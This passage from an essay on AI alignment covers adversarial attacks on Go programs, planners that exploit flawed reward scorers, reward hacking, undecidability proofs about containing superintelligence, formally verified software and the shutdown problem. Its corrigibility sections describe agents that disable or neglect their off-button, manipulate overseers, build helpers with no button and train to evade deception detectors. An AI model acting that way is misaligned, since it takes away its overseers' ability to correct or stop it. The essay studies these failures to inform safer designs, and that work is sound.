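The best example from Gilmer and colleagues is a vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign. Many papers raised the concern that he might subtly alter the sign, but he could knock it over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a sign detector that resists invisible changes if it is worse at recognising ordinary signs.

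They ask researchers to describe an attacker with "meaningful restrictions" and to avoid contests that one side always wins. An omnipotent attacker has no restrictions and would always win. However, much of their complaint is that the papers restricted attackers in the wrong way, since real attackers aren't limited to tiny changes. The ring attack is realistic in the sense they ask for, because the adversary makes only legal moves and a person has used the same strategy on a public server.

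Carlsmith writes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that image models misclassify adversarial examples that wouldn't fool a person, but may still be reliable enough for real use, even on unfamiliar kinds of picture. He suggests that AIs with strange motivations could be similar, because what matters is how they behave on the dangerous inputs they actually receive. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, not to the omnipotence test, and he still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such AIs once they are smarter than people.

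Go is also hard to use against the omnipotence test because KataGo loses by misjudging a position, whereas Yudkowsky's test is about what an AI would choose if nothing limited it. A program can be bad at spotting rings without having any harmful aim. The Go results matter more directly for his self-pausing design, which needs an AI to notice when a situation is unfamiliar. KataGo's own estimate gave no such warning. Wang and colleagues did find signals inside its network that distinguished ring positions from very similar ones, and somebody could perhaps build an alarm from them. But the researchers already knew what to look for.

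### When the AI does the searching

Carlsmith's comparison is most reassuring if dangerous inputs turn up by chance or through malice. Unlike an image classifier, which receives its pictures from outside, a planning AI generates the plans it evaluates.

In an online forum discussion, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, one contributor answers that "the planning module of the agent will try to break alignment". He has in mind an AI with a learned scorer, which rates outcomes, and a planner, which searches for the plan with the highest score. If the scorer badly overrates a few harmful plans, the search will favour those plans even if no outsider supplies them.

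Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but outscores every harmless plan. A tester who inspects 3,000 random plans has a 99.7 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Now suppose the AI generates *n* random plans and carries out the one with the highest score. It chooses a harmful plan whenever it generates at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*. That probability is about 0.1 per cent for a thousand plans, 63 per cent for a million and over 99.99 per cent for ten million, even though harmful plans are equally rare in each case.

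A developer who wants to meet the bounded standard therefore has to measure failures among the plans the AI selects, not among typical plans, and repeat the measurement after giving the AI more time to search.

This happens in training too. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call it specification gaming when a system satisfies the wording of an objective without achieving what its designers intended, much as a student can copy homework to get good marks. This is still a problem. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes reward hacking, his term for the harm caused by optimising a badly specified reward, as a chief concern of alignment research.

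KataGo has a scorer and a planner of this kind, and its search usually makes it play better. In Go, a search that goes far enough reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine who has won. But an AI planning in the outside world may have no such result to check against before it acts. If its scorer is wrong about a plan, searching through more plans can make the error more harmful.

### How much depends on the design

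The alignment researcher Alex Turner accepts that such a search is dangerous, but he thinks the remedy is to stop building AIs that aim to score well under a grading scheme. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he objects that these designs need the scheme to withstand everything the AI can devise. Such an AI has a reason to look for grading errors in its favour. He argues that an AI that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person would expect from its plan does not care about diamonds. He calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

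Turner is criticizing the perfect grader, not the omnipotence test. He largely agrees with Yudkowsky on this point, since the non-adversarial principle rules out an AI that searches for mistakes in its own grader.

Another contributor to the forum discussion defends a similar alternative. The example is an AI that wants diamonds and can choose what to think about. Its idea of a diamond is right in ordinary cases, though a clever fake would fool it. Because its training rewarded it for making diamonds, it has no particular reason to look for fakes. People plan this way too. Someone choosing a holiday doesn't usually hire a writer to produce the most persuasive brochure possible and then do what it says.

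The first contributor replied that a new environment may allow fakes that were impossible in training, and that making one could then be an obvious idea. His opponent agreed that an AI *could* push in that direction but denied that it *will*, and said he wasn't claiming to know how to give an AI such a goal. The opponent's argument is a reason to look for designs that don't need a perfect scorer, but it doesn't show that any existing system has such a design.

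The reply to Carlsmith therefore applies most strongly to an AI that generates many plans and keeps the one that scores highest, and less strongly to a program that only predicts text. The first contributor thought such language models needed to be robust only because members of the public try to break them. But training a language model with rewards is also a form of search. It strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward, so a model that comes across a loophole can learn to exploit it without planning to.

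Developers have some control over this pressure. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research institute FAR.AI, considers a main AI that works with a flawed helper, such as a second model that supplies its rewards or inspects it for hidden goals. The main AI is more likely to exploit the helper if its training rewards it for the helper's approval or if it understands its own situation, and less likely if its goal has little to do with what the helper reports. A team using an imperfect deception detector would be wise to keep the detector's verdicts out of the training reward, because including them may train the AI to evade the detector.

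## The proof that no program can recognise every harmful program

An AI could not evade a deception detector that never made a mistake, but mathematicians have known since the 1930s that some kinds of perfect detector cannot exist. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this result to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. The argument depends on defining a superintelligent machine as one that can, among other things, run any program. This makes it the clearest case for checking the charge that some demands make alignment impossible by definition.

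### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts down from ten to zero finishes, while one that counts up from one until it reaches zero never does. The halting problem is to write a program that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether that program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program can exist.

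Suppose somebody had written a program, H, that could always tell whether a given program would finish on a given input. We could then use H to write another program, Q. Q takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If H outputs "finishes", Q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", Q stops. When Q is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts. H is therefore wrong about Q, so a program that is always right cannot exist. Computer scientists call a problem of this kind undecidable.

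Running the program cannot always show whether it will finish. If it finishes, the observer has an answer, but if it is still running after a year, it might finish later or run forever.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property of a program's results, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it ever prints the number 7. Anyone can check whether a program is under a hundred lines long, because that depends only on its text.

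### From a harm detector to a halting detector

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harm. Suppose a program called Harm could always correctly determine whether running a given program on a given input would hurt people. Let T be any program and I any input. The proof has four steps.

1. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation from the outside world and, if T finishes, carries out some harmful act.
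2. T cannot hurt anyone while it is isolated, so HaltHarm does harm if T finishes and does none if T runs for ever.
3. Give HaltHarm to the detector, without running it. If the detector answers "harmful", T finishes on I. If it answers "harmless", T never does.
4. This works for every T and I, so the detector would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve the halting problem, the detector cannot exist.

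For example, T might search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach proposed this in 1742, and mathematicians had still not proved or disproved it when the paper appeared. HaltHarm is harmless if the conjecture is true and harmful if it is false, so a perfect detector would have to settle it and countless others like it. An engineer could delete the program's last step and make it safe without settling the conjecture.

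Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result from harm detectors to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, that its input may be as complicated as the state of the world, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms people. Containing the machine means stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. That requires a perfect harm detector for arbitrary programs, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

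*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version narrowed the claim to "total containment" and added that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero. The bounded standard allows for such an error rate, but a low average over all programs is less reassuring if the AI chooses which program to run.

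The Max Planck Society was less careful in its press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The title is a forecast, but the text supports only the claim that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm.

### A pump that cannot exceed its limit

The theorem rules out a procedure that judges every program correctly, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes this its main point. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. It also points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

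A slightly more useful program might control a medicine pump. Once an hour, it requests a recommended dose *r* from another program that nobody understands. If no number arrives within a second, it gives nothing. If *r* is below 0 it gives 0, if *r* is above 5 it gives 5 units, and otherwise it gives *r*. If harm is defined as a dose above 5 units, the controller never does harm, because none of these cases produces such a dose. The proof holds for every program that might supply *r*, including one that never finishes and one far more intelligent than the engineer.

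But five units might be too much for a child, and some patients would die if they received nothing. The proof covers neither possibility, because the definition of harm left them out.

A safety checker can also avoid Rice's theorem if it is allowed to reject some harmless programs. If it approves only programs that come with a valid proof of harmlessness, it will never approve a harmful one, though it will reject many harmless ones. The theorem concerns checkers that must reject every harmful program and approve every harmless one, and Alfonseca and colleagues require both when they define containment. Yudkowsky's whitelist for plans also drops the requirement to approve everything harmless. A checker of this kind could be safe by rejecting everything, so its value depends on how many useful programs it approves.

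*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) bases part of its argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, some harmless programs cannot be proved harmless from those axioms. A designer can avoid building such programs if a program that has been proved harmless can do the job.

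Alfonseca and colleagues use a different comparison to show how hard checking could be in practice. A busy beaver is a machine that starts with a blank tape and writes at least as many marks before stopping as any other machine with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 the five-state case was still open. The best candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining machines and confirmed that no five-state machine runs longer than the candidate before stopping. Mathematicians therefore solved one case of an undecidable problem, but it took them decades even for machines with only five states. CSER concedes that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

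### Verified software and its assumptions

Engineers have nevertheless proved useful things about programs far larger than the pump controller. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. Its developers used a computer to check a proof that its code does exactly what its specification describes. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines the proof covers, although people have found defects in every class of code it does not cover.

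seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be correct for the proofs to hold: about 340 lines of low-level code for one family of processors, about 1,200 lines that start the system, and the hardware itself. The proofs also assume that devices that write directly to memory behave correctly. The confidentiality proof does not cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations. A cosmic ray that flips a bit of memory would void the guarantee, and the developers say there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

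CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. According to its manual, its developers have proved that the translated program behaves as the rules of the original language require. Some parts needed to produce a running program are unverified, including the preprocessor, assembler, linker and libraries, according to AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*. Researchers used about six years of processor time trying to make a development version of CompCert produce wrong code from randomly generated programs. By early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could no longer find such errors. The bugs they had found earlier were in parts without a proof.

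Alfonseca and colleagues know about this work but think it cannot help with superintelligence. They argue that formal verification applies to restricted programs and inputs, whereas a machine meant to deal with epidemics or climate change needs a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. In an essay on predicting AI behaviour, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less reassured by this, because they expect any highly intelligent system to be able to simulate every program. They say that language models already can if they have somewhere to store data. They argue that, strictly speaking, nobody can show that such a system is safe.

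seL4 is a counterexample to that last claim, at least for some definitions of safety. People can run any application they like on top of it, including malicious ones, and in a correctly configured system the proof still guarantees that no application changes data without authorisation. The developers didn't have to predict what each application would compute, because they proved something about the limits on what it could do with the result. HaltHarm is dangerous only because its author gave it a harmful operation to carry out at the end.

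This works less well for an AI whose permitted outputs can do harm. If an AI may send messages, a kernel can stop it from altering files but cannot determine whether a message will persuade someone to commit a crime. A neural network also differs greatly from 10,000 lines of code with a precise specification, since it has billions of learned numbers and no specification of good conduct.

### Machines that have to stop

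In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can verify arbitrary AIs and propose building AIs only from verified parts. They assume a "judge", a program that examines an AI's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. Developers start with a finite set of components that provably satisfy the judge, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve this property. They can build infinitely many systems this way, all of which satisfy the judge.

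An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always finishes. If the input is *L* bits long, a tester could in principle run the judge on all 2^*L* possible inputs. But 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of text, allow more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable output with a safe default. The pump controller does this when it replaces a dose of 9 with a dose of 5.

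The guarantee can fail when a model runs in a loop. Each call to a language model finishes, but an AI agent that keeps making calls may never stop, and a judge that waits for the agent's final output may then have nothing to examine. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to halt. The simplest method is a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

They also propose a utility function, *U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *C*(*t*), where *R* is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C* is a cost that rises with time *t*. Eventually *C* exceeds every possible reward, so continuing is no longer worthwhile. But this stops only an AI that pursues *U*, and the scheme is supposed to settle whether an AI pursues the objective its designers chose. A counter outside the AI's control doesn't have this weakness, though whether an AI would accept being stopped is a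 separate problem that has its own theorems.

Halting does not make an AI aligned, as Melo and colleagues say. An AI can do something terrible and then stop. Halting only makes it possible in principle to check, and the check may still require too much computation. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as a tractable scale. A million computers, each checking a billion cases a second, would need about 38 years to get through that many.

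The hardest part is writing the judge. For the pump, harm meant a number above 5, but nobody has a comparable formula for harm to people in general. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to another molecule. As far as anyone knows, the work is harmless. Then a new pathogen emerges that relies on a similar binding, and the same help could become dangerous. A judge could approve the AI's output correctly, given everything known at the time, and still let the harm through. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this difficulty by writing a harmful operation into their machine's language, so their proof also assumes that harm has already been defined.

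Gumbau Mezquita makes a different argument against the halting proposal. He grants that an exhaustive search could check one fixed, finite system, although the search might be impossibly long. But a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no single procedure can check every finite system. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a general AI needs a guarantee that covers them all because it may rewrite itself into any of them. He also proves that, for some ways that programs might rewrite themselves, no algorithm can always tell beforehand whether a safe program will still be safe after its next change.

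He accepts that this doesn't make self-modifying systems unsafe. His theorem is again about a procedure that must work for every program, and a designer could allow only changes that come with a proof. He considers that a sacrifice of generality, largely because of how he defines the term. A system whose behaviour has stopped evolving is, "by definition, a system that has ceased to be general". A language model frozen after training would count as narrow under this definition, however many kinds of job it could do. The charge of making safety impossible by definition fits this argument well.

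### A missing guarantee and a likely failure

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws a stronger conclusion. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he uses impossibility results like these from several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He and Mario Brcic collected many of these results in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021). Alfonseca and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which he wrote that an AI should never be let out of its box "regardless of circumstances".

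If "fully" means with a guarantee that covers every possible program, the theorems support him, but they give no reason to think that loss of control is likely. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning applies to calculators. No procedure can decide for every program whether it always calculates correctly, yet people build reliable calculators. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly concede that people use phone apps even though nobody can prove that opening one won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. They doubt only that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

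How much a small risk matters depends on its size, which undecidability doesn't determine. Two AIs that both lack a guarantee of safety can carry very different risks. If one has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, independently of other years, its chance over a century is about 63 per cent. If the other's yearly chance is one in a million, its chance over a century is about one in ten thousand.

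Yampolskiy's side has a better argument about who must produce the evidence. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the burden of proof on whoever claims that an AI is safe, and a developer can't meet it by pointing out that nobody has proved the AI dangerous. They also offer an argument that avoids the calculator objection because it is about particular AIs. They suggest that no intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. If a simple procedure could predict whether an AI would act safely, the AI could run it on itself and learn the result early, so they conclude that no such procedure exists. But a safety prediction need not reveal what the AI will decide, just as a prisoner can know that he will still be in his cell tonight without knowing how he will spend the evening.

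Newer papers add similar barriers. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) sets out five barriers and includes a theorem that safe policies have "measure zero", meaning that they make up a vanishing share of all possible policies. A policy picked at random would therefore almost certainly be unsafe, but the theorem doesn't rule out choosing a safe one on purpose, just as anyone can choose a whole number even though whole numbers make up a vanishing share of the number line.

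Großmann reports a 2026 result by Agarwal that checking alignment over all inputs is undecidable for AIs that can run any program, and computationally hard even for simple neural networks. He also cites Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. He argues from these results that alignment is not solvable, but acknowledges that the limits on verification are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to check. He concludes that safety needs continual work because no developer can verify it once and for all.

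### Whether the omnipotence test needs these theorems

Yudkowsky's argument for the omnipotence test does not rely on undecidability, and he does not ask for provable alignment. He asks programmers why they wouldn't write a different program, a question that would make little sense if he thought they had to judge whatever program they were given.

For the same reason, a critic can't use Rice's theorem to show that no design passes the test. The theorem leaves open whether some design is safe at every level of capability, and the pump controller is, in a limited sense. But the controller would not help anyone pass Yudkowsky's test, because an omnipotent AI that wanted to give 9 units would give 9 units. To prove that a design meets the universal reading, a designer would have to prove something about what the AI chooses, and nobody knows how to write the specification for that.

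The fail-safe reading is less demanding, though undecidability limits it too. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that no procedure can decide for every program whether it displays superintelligence, so a self-pausing AI could not have a perfect detector for every new ability. It doesn't need one if it pauses whenever it cannot confirm that its abilities are still within the range that people have checked, but it will then often stop when nothing is wrong.

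## Designing an agent that accepts being switched off

An AI that suspended itself as soon as anybody started it would pass the omnipotence test, but it would be useless. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) considers giving an AI the goal of its own shutdown, and notes that such an AI, if it has access to its off-button, "will simply push it and be done". It is harder to make an AI that does useful work and still stops when people tell it to. A step counter, as in the halting-machine proposal, stops an AI on schedule, but people may also want to stop it early because they dislike what it is doing. An AI clever enough to foresee this could try to prevent it.

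### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its standard form. The colleagues were Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford. They call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off, and they study a small case, an agent with a shutdown button. They want it to meet five requirements:

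1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It does not try to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or get others to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

A simple program meets these requirements easily. They are harder to meet for agents that can consider disabling the off button, talking people out of pressing it, or building a helper that has no button.

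Soares and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of penalising the agent for deception and tampering. They argue that the agent would still have a reason to keep the button from being pressed, so it would look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. Their objection is an early form of the non-adversarial principle.

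Arbital describes a series of patches meant to make a coffee-fetching AI accept being switched off. If its designers reward it for having a shutdown button, it has a reason to keep the button and stop anyone from pressing it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want it pressed, it has a reason to change what people want. If they reward it for shutting down after a press, it has a reason to build a second agent that will fetch the coffee anyway.

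### Paying an agent to be indifferent

Soares and colleagues represent the agent's goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is given that action.

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 from finishing its task and 0 from being shut down. Its programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5, and disabling the button reduces the agent's utility by 1. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it disables the button, its utility is 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button.

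The programmers could pay the agent, in utility, for shutting down. The table assumes that pressing its own button also costs the agent 1.

| Payment for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 | disables it |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | leaves it alone |
| 14 | 12 | 9 | 13 | presses it |

Rewarding an agent too much for being shut down is dangerous as well as wasteful. If the agent cannot reach its own shutdown button, it may do something harmful so that people will press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this objection is not so serious.

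If tampering lowers the agent's utility by 1, any reward for shutdown between 8 and 12 works. If tampering lowers it by only 0.1, the reward has to be between 9.8 and 10.2. The reward also has to change with the value of the task, since an agent whose task suddenly becomes worth 1,000 will no longer accept shutdown for 10.

A method called utility indifference makes this adjustment automatically. Armstrong introduced it in *Utility indifference* (2010) with the example of a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the guard or the detonator, and Armstrong wanted one that was indifferent to whether the explosion happened.

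Let *U*ₙ be the agent's ordinary utility, *U*ₛ a utility that rewards shutting down, and *a* whatever the agent does before the programmers decide. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives *U*ₙ. If somebody does, it receives *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*), where

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*].

E is the expected value. The correction replaces the value the agent expects from shutdown with the value it would have expected from carrying on, so both cases are always worth the same to it. Once somebody has pressed the button, *f*(*a*) is fixed and *U*ₛ is the only part the agent can still improve, which it does by shutting down. Until then, it behaves exactly like an agent that believes nobody will ever press the button. In the example, it leaves the button alone because that is worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9.

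### An agent that lets its button break

Suppose the button needs upkeep that lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. The compensated agent expects 9.9 if it maintains the button, whether or not anyone presses it, and 10 if it doesn't, so it lets the button break. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will make this choice however small the gain and however bad the loss of shutdown would be.

The paper's example is an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the shutdown button takes any extra effort, the agent won't do it. The programmers might subtract a million from *U*ₛ if the machines keep running, but *f*(*a*) adds the million back.

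The method can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. In another example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The agent values every plan as if the button will not be pressed. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating might fix this. They are less hopeful about fixing the neglected upkeep, because the compensation itself causes it.

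An agent should not protect its shutdown button above everything else, because it might waste huge resources checking again and again that it could still shut down. It is also unclear what shutting down means for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Stopping every crane at once could injure people nearby, while dismantling the work safely might take days.

The same arithmetic raises a problem for the omnipotence test. An omnipotent agent can disable its button without losing any utility, so the compensated agent gets 10 whether it disables the button or not. Utility indifference removes the motive to tamper with the button without adding a motive to leave it alone, so the agent would melt the button down for scrap if that gained it 0.1.

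### Thornley's theorems and the dog that drops things

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley drops the requirement about building other agents and still finds the rest hard to meet. He proves three theorems about agents that meet a few harmless-looking conditions. According to the published abstract, the theorems "suggest" that such agents will often interfere with the button, either to cause or to prevent a press, even when they must give something up to do so. An earlier version of the abstract used the word "show".

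His first theorem concerns an agent that can make a press less likely, make it more likely, or leave the button alone. He assumes that

- its preferences between two options don't depend on what else is available;
- if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
- it prefers better chances of better results;
- it ignores shifts of probability between results it is indifferent between;
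- it plans by working backwards from what it expects to choose later;
- it doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Such an agent will reliably act to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will act to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one.

Thornley also found that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit a day for as long as it runs. If it values each day's earnings at 90 per cent of the previous day's, its future is worth 10 units. At 99 per cent, its future is worth 100 units, so it has ten times as much to lose from shutdown.

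*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects mainly to the assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has picked up, but drops it when he asks. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anybody has asked it to stop. A request can change those preferences, because it gives the agent evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that respects people's wishes may also mind disobeying them.

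Thornley argued that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that designers need such training only if the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and to resist requests to stop. He writes that his dog does not always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". Thorstad's reply is fair as a criticism of the theorem, but it relies on the AI caring enough about people to listen to them. A designer who could count on that would need a shutdown button much less.

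Thorstad also criticises a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. They show that, for a sufficiently patient agent, each function favouring shutdown in an unfamiliar situation has a counterpart, with two rewards swapped, that favours staying on. If there are many other places the agent could keep returning to, most of the functions it might have learned favour staying on. Thorstad compares this to assuming that someone who has learned not to steal goats is as likely as not to steal an albino snake. Real training carries over to new cases, though imperfectly, so the assumption of equal likelihood is hard to defend.

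### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley's theorem applies only if the agent prefers one result to the other, so his proposed solution is an agent that has no preference between stopping early and stopping late.

Thornley wants agents to be undecided between any two courses of events that last for different lengths of time, while keeping ordinary preferences between courses of the same length. Being undecided in this sense is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two identical coats will choose the one that is a pound cheaper, but someone who can't decide between becoming a surgeon and becoming a violinist will usually still be undecided after being offered an extra pound for surgery.

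Thornley adds a rule called Timestep Dominance in an online essay version of *The Shutdown Problem*. Under this rule, the agent avoids an option that is worse for some shutdown time and no better for any other. In his example, disabling the shutdown button leaves the agent with −1 instead of 0 if it stops early, and with 9 instead of 10 if it finishes. Disabling the button is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) derives a related result: under further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each shutdown time is.

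If the agent loses nothing by disabling the button, however, the rule gives it no reason to leave the button alone or to give up 0.1 for upkeep. Thornley can reply that in practice an agent nearly always loses something by resisting, but Yudkowsky's test assumes that it loses nothing.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to train such agents in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares and collects coins before time runs out. The agent could delay the end by stepping on a button. The researchers gave it less reward for coins when it kept choosing games of the same length, so it learned to vary the length at random. They measured how neutral it was about length by how evenly it divided its games between the possible lengths, and how useful it was by comparing its coins with the most it could have collected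 in a game of that length. The agents learned to do well on both measures.

A follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested agents with larger neural networks on games they had not seen in training. With two standard training algorithms, the agents scored 11 and 17 per cent higher on usefulness than agents trained with a conventional reward. The researchers also fine-tuned language models and tested them on choices where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Across four models, the share of answers that did so was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for conventionally trained versions. It was 17 to 27 points lower on a test where influencing shutdown had little expected benefit. The training therefore carried over to a new kind of choice, but reductions of this size are far from guaranteeing that an agent will accept being switched off.

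Thorstad thinks an agent can get a full usefulness score while collecting fewer coins than it could have. Suppose a short game contains one coin that the agent can reach and a long game contains two. A conventional agent presses the button to get the long game and collects two coins. A neutral agent plays the long game half the time and averages 1.5. Both get full marks for usefulness, because each collects all it can in the time it has. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. According to Thorstad, the researchers acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. A defender of the method would say that the researchers wanted an agent willing to give up coins, since it won't fight for more time.

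### Nayebi's five scores

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi ranks utilities instead of balancing them against one another. Nayebi first shows that no agent that maximises a single reward can meet all five requirements throughout a certain class of environments. In these environments, shutdown earns nothing, some catastrophes earn a positive reward, and tampering with the reward signal earns more than twice what any real work can. An agent that maximises reward has an obvious motive to tamper under these conditions, so the result follows largely from the assumptions.

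Nayebi's agent has five separate scores, which reward it, in order of priority, for waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval. If the agent loses 100 points by acting without approval and can gain at most 90 elsewhere, it waits. The task score has a fixed maximum, so greater power can't raise that gain above 100. Unlike the compensated agent, this one has a reason to leave its button alone even when disabling it would take no effort.

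The design depends heavily on the human who gives approval. Nayebi proves that an agent can accept every correction and still do more harm than good. His guarantee of overall benefit assumes that the overseer refuses whenever going ahead looks worse than shutdown. The agent may also look for actions that the scores fail to penalise, as Soares and colleagues warned about penalties in general. Nayebi regards the remaining task, learning accurate scores, as an ordinary machine-learning problem, but the repeated attempts to repair KataGo suggest that it could still be very hard.

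His guarantee for many steps also applies only to agents that heavily discount future reward. It limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, provided that three safety margins each exceed 2*W*γ/(1 − γ). *W* is roughly the sum of the five weights, and γ is the discount factor, the value now of one unit of reward at the next step. One margin is always smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, which is less than a quarter of *W*, so the condition can hold only if γ is below one ninth.

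An agent that short-sighted would rather have one coin now than nine at the next step. Even for such an agent, the upper limit on the chance of failure grows more than ninefold with each extra step. The theorem as stated does not cover an agent that plans a project lasting months.

### Keeping the agent uncertain about its goal

All these designs assume that the agent knows its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses an older alternative, the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the agent is unsure what people want and treats their decisions as evidence.

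Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the agent's user, and only the user knows which. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0, the same as if it switched itself off. If it lets the user decide, the user will allow the plan only if it is worth 10, so the expected value is 5. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its off-switch.

An agent that allows itself to be switched off because it can learn from the human's decision loses that reason if it can learn the same thing another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with another source of information may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that scans its user's brain. Soares and colleagues raise a different worry, that an AI designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates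 or stimulants work better, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

*The Veto Variable* conjectures that agents normally have settled goals, but acknowledges that training that rewards deference might produce stable corrigibility instead. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe agent must both be uncertain about human goals and have gaps in its preferences.

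### Rules about actions

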